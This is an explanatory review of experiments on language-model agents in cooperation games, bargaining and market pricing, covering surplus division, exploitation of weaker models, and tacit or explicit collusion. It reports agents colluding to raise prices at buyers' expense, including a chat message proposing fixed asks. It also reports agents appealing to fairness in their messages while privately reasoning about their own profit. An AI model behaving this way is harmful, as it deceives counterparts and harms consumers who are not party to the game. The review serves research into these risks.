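Some reasoning models also bargain when they have nothing to gain from it, which a correct calculation of self-interest can't explain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others and unconditional cooperation was the best strategy. OpenAI's o3 still used terms like "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, and GPT-5 Mini proposed trades even though there was no market.

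The way reasoning models are trained might make them less cooperative. Developers train them largely on problems, such as mathematics and programming, in which each answer gets its own score, and the models could carry a habit of looking for the highest-scoring answer over to games. Li and Shirado suggest a related cause, which is that reasoning methods came partly from work on beating people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Neither idea has direct support, because none of these experiments varied that training.

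Another likely cause is that models weren't given a goal in either 2025 experiment. A model that works through a game step by step may then guess that it should maximise its own points, as GPT-4o did when it wrote "ensure self-interest". This can't explain the drops that Liu and colleagues found, since their prompt stated a long-term goal.

They also showed that more forward-looking reasoning can raise cooperation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, keeping only examples that focused on long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it wasn't fine-tuned on. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned both to cooperate and to look ahead. It also played copies of itself, so these results don't show whether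 it would stop cooperating with a partner who kept defecting.

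## Do stronger models take more from weaker partners and third parties?

More capable language models usually negotiate better deals, and they usually keep more of the gain when the other side is weaker. But a model's developer can matter as much as its capability, and an uneven deal doesn't show that the stronger model was trying to take advantage. Language models acting as sellers can also cooperate to keep prices high, which hurts buyers, who aren't players in the game. There is no clear evidence that more capable models do this more.

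### Creating value and dividing it

Suppose a machine costs a seller 100 to make and is worth 180 to a buyer. A sale creates a *joint surplus* of 80 whatever the price, and at a price of 140 each side gains 40. The buyer then switches to a better negotiator, which finds that early delivery is worth another 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20. Early delivery would raise the joint surplus to 110, and the price would determine how the two sides split it.

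| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary delivery at 140** | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| **Early delivery at 164** | 44 | 66 | 110 | 40% |
| **Early delivery at 150** | 30 | 80 | 110 | 27% |

At 164, both sides do better than in the first deal, although the split is less equal. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. At any price below 160, the better negotiator still creates value but leaves the seller worse off than in the first deal.

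### More than 5,000 negotiations

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how both quantities change with capability. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In the three types of game, agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided how to fund shared projects. The researchers also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how much the agents' interests conflicted.

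They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ratings work as in chess, so people should prefer the answer of a model rated 100 points higher about 64% of the time. The ratings put every company's models on one scale, but they measure how much people like a model's answers, and a higher rating may reflect size, generation or training.

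Zhang and colleagues found that as agents became more capable, they achieved more of the possible joint surplus, but the stronger agents also extracted more from the weaker ones. They report that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models, though they don't give a rating for the shift in the abstract. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement.

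Calling a deal exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, uses the *Nash bargaining solution* as its standard for item allocation and treaties. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. For the machine with early delivery, the price would be 175 and each side would gain 55. By this standard, a buyer who pays 164 takes 11 more than its fair share, even though the seller is better off than before the buyer switched negotiators. For shared projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each player pays according to how much it benefits.

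The overall trend has exceptions. One version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* says that when competition is high, the effect of capability is not monotone, so a more capable model doesn't always do better. This claim is tentative because another version omits it. Both versions report that giving models more reasoning tokens doesn't reliably improve their bargaining, and that treaty bargaining absorbs differences in capability more stably than the other two games. The thesis, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaties. Its preliminary results with more than two players suggest that capable models can keep their advantage and sometimes increase it through coalitions.

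A model that is good at creating value isn't always equally good at competing for it. In another bargaining game, *SidConArena* (2026), stronger models earned more when copies of one model filled every seat. The ranking of models from these games was related but not identical to the ranking from games where different models played each other.

### Dominance in simple bargaining games

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In their main game, an item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so the price only determined how they split a fixed surplus of 20. Each model played 120 games in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to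 GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

In a second game, one model proposed how to divide some resources and the two negotiated, with both getting nothing if they failed to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. If there were 100 units to divide, as in the original version of this game, GPT-4.1 mini got at most 17 on average. Once two players agree in either of these games, one can gain only at the other's expense, so these results show who takes more but give little evidence of whether stronger models create more.

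Ríos and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't lead models to a common rational strategy. One piece of evidence is anchoring, in which the first number strongly influences the outcome. Across 100 games between copies of the same model, the rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Sellers also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost them. This may be rational for the seller. If a high opening brings a high price, a skilled seller should open high, and the best opening depends largely on what the seller thinks the buyer will pay. Anchoring is more worrying in the buyer, who could presumably have pushed the price down.

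### A Bayesian benchmark for bargaining

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, July 2026) compares models' bargaining with a Bayesian calculation. It covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller starts by giving each a 50% chance. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds. Each player has a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, and both players know both factors. For a player with a factor of 0.9, a deal loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay.

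The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is a best response to the other's, given its beliefs, and each player uses Bayes' rule to update those beliefs after seeing the other's offers. If the buyer proposes first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller proposes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

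| | Surplus captured | Rounds | Surplus after discounting for delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship models** | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline models** | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **All nine models** | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| **Bayesian benchmark** | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | 0% |

The flagship models found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, and after discounting they did no better. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took the most rounds and kept 50.8% of the surplus after discounting, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, kept 79.3%. This discounting is partly artificial, because a round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test.

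This benchmark also assumes that both sides play the equilibrium. Against a partner who expects to haggle for three rounds, the best response may be to haggle too, so some of the delay could be sensible for each model even though it's wasteful for the pair. The distance from the benchmark therefore isn't a payoff gap in the sense used for scripted opponents.

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the less capable GPT-5 mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

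| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5 mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5 mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got a larger share in either role. A GPT-5 mini seller kept 58.1% of the surplus against a copy of itself but only 47.7% against GPT-5.2. Mixed pairs created about as much surplus as matched ones, so this seller also earned less in total, like the one who sold the machine for 150. GPT-5.2 gained partly by holding out. Negotiations averaged 2.46 rounds when it was the seller and 2.03 when GPT-5 mini sold to it. More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without changing the size of the surplus or how the two sides divided it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result for reasoning tokens.

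Liang and Xu mention similar results from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which employees' Claude agents traded real belongings. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. People can also be the weaker side. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in cases from a negotiation course.

### Developer or capability?

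Capability predicts a model's share of the surplus less well when the two models come from different companies. When models played against copies of themselves, the buyer got between 38% and 42% of the surplus with OpenAI's three models, between 44% and 54% with Google's, and between 53% and 91% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then paired the companies' flagship models with each other. The figures below are each model's average share against the other two.

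| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 60.2% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but gave away far more as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer predicts the direction of the split more reliably than the model's capability rank does.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because all three models in the table are flagships, so the experiment didn't pair a strong model from one company with a weak one from another. Three tiers are also a much coarser measure of capability than a shared rating. The buyer's share varied by 39 points among Alibaba's models, more than the 30-point difference between Alibaba's and OpenAI's averages. Developer-specific tendencies are compatible with the trend Zhang and colleagues found, which averages over many more models.

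The discount factors in the prompt affected the split more than either. The main experiment's design explains only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and the discount factors account for 90% of that explained variation. The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the benchmark does. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13%, but the models gave it 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium gives it about 91%, but the models gave it 71%. In this game, therefore, a model that moved closer to the Bayesian benchmark would take more from an impatient partner.

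### When sellers cooperate against buyers

The prisoner's dilemma affects only its two players. Competing sellers face a similar dilemma, but when they solve it by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each with a unit cost of 1. The last row of the table is calculated from Lee's demand formula.

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
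|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| **Customers who buy** | 98% | 76% |
| **Profit per seller, per potential customer** | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| **Buyers' surplus, per potential customer** | 1.02 | 0.36 |

When prices move from the competitive to the monopoly level, the four sellers gain 0.48 in total and the buyers lose 0.66. Each seller is tempted to undercut the others, because cutting its price to about 1.60 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns it about 0.36 for a round. By the grim-trigger formula, the threat of a permanent return to competitive prices prevents this if the continuation probability is at least about 0.56. A selfish Bayesian seller who expects its rivals to retaliate this way would therefore keep its price high.

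Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs simpler than language models, which learn prices by trial and error, can keep them above the competitive level without communicating. The programs punish a price cut for a while and then gradually return to high prices. But they usually need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would collude without these drawbacks.

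In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see recent prices and their own notes but couldn't talk to each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. Their prices soon rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on seemingly innocuous changes in the prompt's wording. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

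Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found something similar when firms choose quantities instead of prices, which economists call *Cournot competition*. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro chose outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and firm $i$ earned

$$x_i\,(15-x_1-x_2).$$

In the single-round equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. The best joint plan is for each to produce 3.75 and earn about 28.1. Both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in round two, the other followed, and by round five both were at 3.75. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but their measure of welfare counts only the two firms. If each firm's profit is its output times the gap between price and cost, that gap rose from 5 to 7.5, and the firms earned more because customers paid higher prices.

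This is weaker evidence of spontaneous collusion than Fish and colleagues' result. In their example prompt for cooperative play, written for another game, Yao and colleagues explain why mutual restraint benefits both players and recommend punishing a partner who exploits it.

### Does collusion rise with capability?

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting, to keep capability roughly equal. When copies of one model ran all four firms, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek Flash 24%. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. This is good evidence that models of a similar class differ in how they set prices, but it doesn't test whether collusive pricing increases with capability.

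In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices but gained less from doing so than any other model except the erratic GPT-5 Nano. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its rivals charged slightly less and took its customers. DeepSeek profited the most, followed by Claude.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied model size and found in simulations that mixing larger and smaller models doesn't prevent collusion. The larger model sets the high price and the smaller one follows. If Lee's pattern also holds there, the larger model would earn less than the smaller one, the reverse of what usually happens in bargaining. Buyers would lose whichever model earned more.

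The way a seller sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets with identical products where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When the models chose one price per round and could see the full record of rivals' prices, they kept prices well above the competitive level. When copies of the same model instead received a summary and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each price in a range, they moved toward competitive prices. A study of capability would have to keep this set-up fixed. Otherwise, a newer model might seem more collusive only because its developers gave it a longer record to read.

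### Intent or uneven skill?

Most of these prompts told the models to pursue their own payoff, so a model that takes more than half is following instructions. An uneven split may also result more from the weaker model's mistakes than from the stronger model's play. In 36% of GPT-4o mini's deals with copies of itself, one side accepted a loss, although Liang and Xu had instructed both sides to reject such deals. A stronger partner could profit from such mistakes without trying to exploit them.

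A model's disposition can also produce an uneven split. Qwen3-Max sellers gave 91% of the surplus to Qwen3-Max buyers, even though two copies of one model have the same general skill. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that models were often right about what the other side wanted but tended to accommodate it instead of using that information to get something in return.

One way to test for intent is to give the stronger model a mistake to exploit. For example, the seller of the machine might forget that early delivery costs an extra 20 and ask for 110, which is 10 less than its total cost. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's costs may accept in good faith, but if the experimenter has told the buyer those costs and it still accepts without comment, it is knowingly taking advantage. A second test is to tell the model to find a fair deal. If it still ends up with most of the surplus,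 the cause is more likely to be a difference in skill, or a partner that concedes easily, than intent.

The experimenter can also tell the model that its partner is weak and see whether its opening offer changes. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers to the other flagships claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, before its partners had made any mistakes. This suggests that it bargains hard, but only a comparison between partners could show whether it demands more from weak ones. Even if it does, the higher demand may be a test, as when a selfish player defects once to see how a trusting opponent responds.

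Models' messages and stated reasoning are useful but less reliable evidence. Liang and Xu used a language model to flag negotiations in which an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning was about its own profit. It flagged some, and their frequency varied with the agent's developer and role. Lee cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

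When sellers set prices without communicating, the experimenter can force one to cut its price and watch the others. If the threat of retaliation is keeping prices high, the others should cut their prices too and later raise them again. Yao and colleagues ran this test with output instead of prices. When one firm raised its output to 5.625, the other went from 3.75 to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first firm had cut back. The agents also increased output in the last two rounds, when they had little or no future cooperation left to protect, so their earlier restraint probably wasn't out of concern for each other's profits. In Lee's settled markets, by contrast, prices were high even though Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

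Explicit agreements are easier to identify. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an informal experiment in which models tried to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", and told it not to undercut. Nobody had instructed the models to collude. Under competition law, high prices generally count as collusion only if there was an agreement. Because of this legal meaning, Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for their own agents, which do not communicate.
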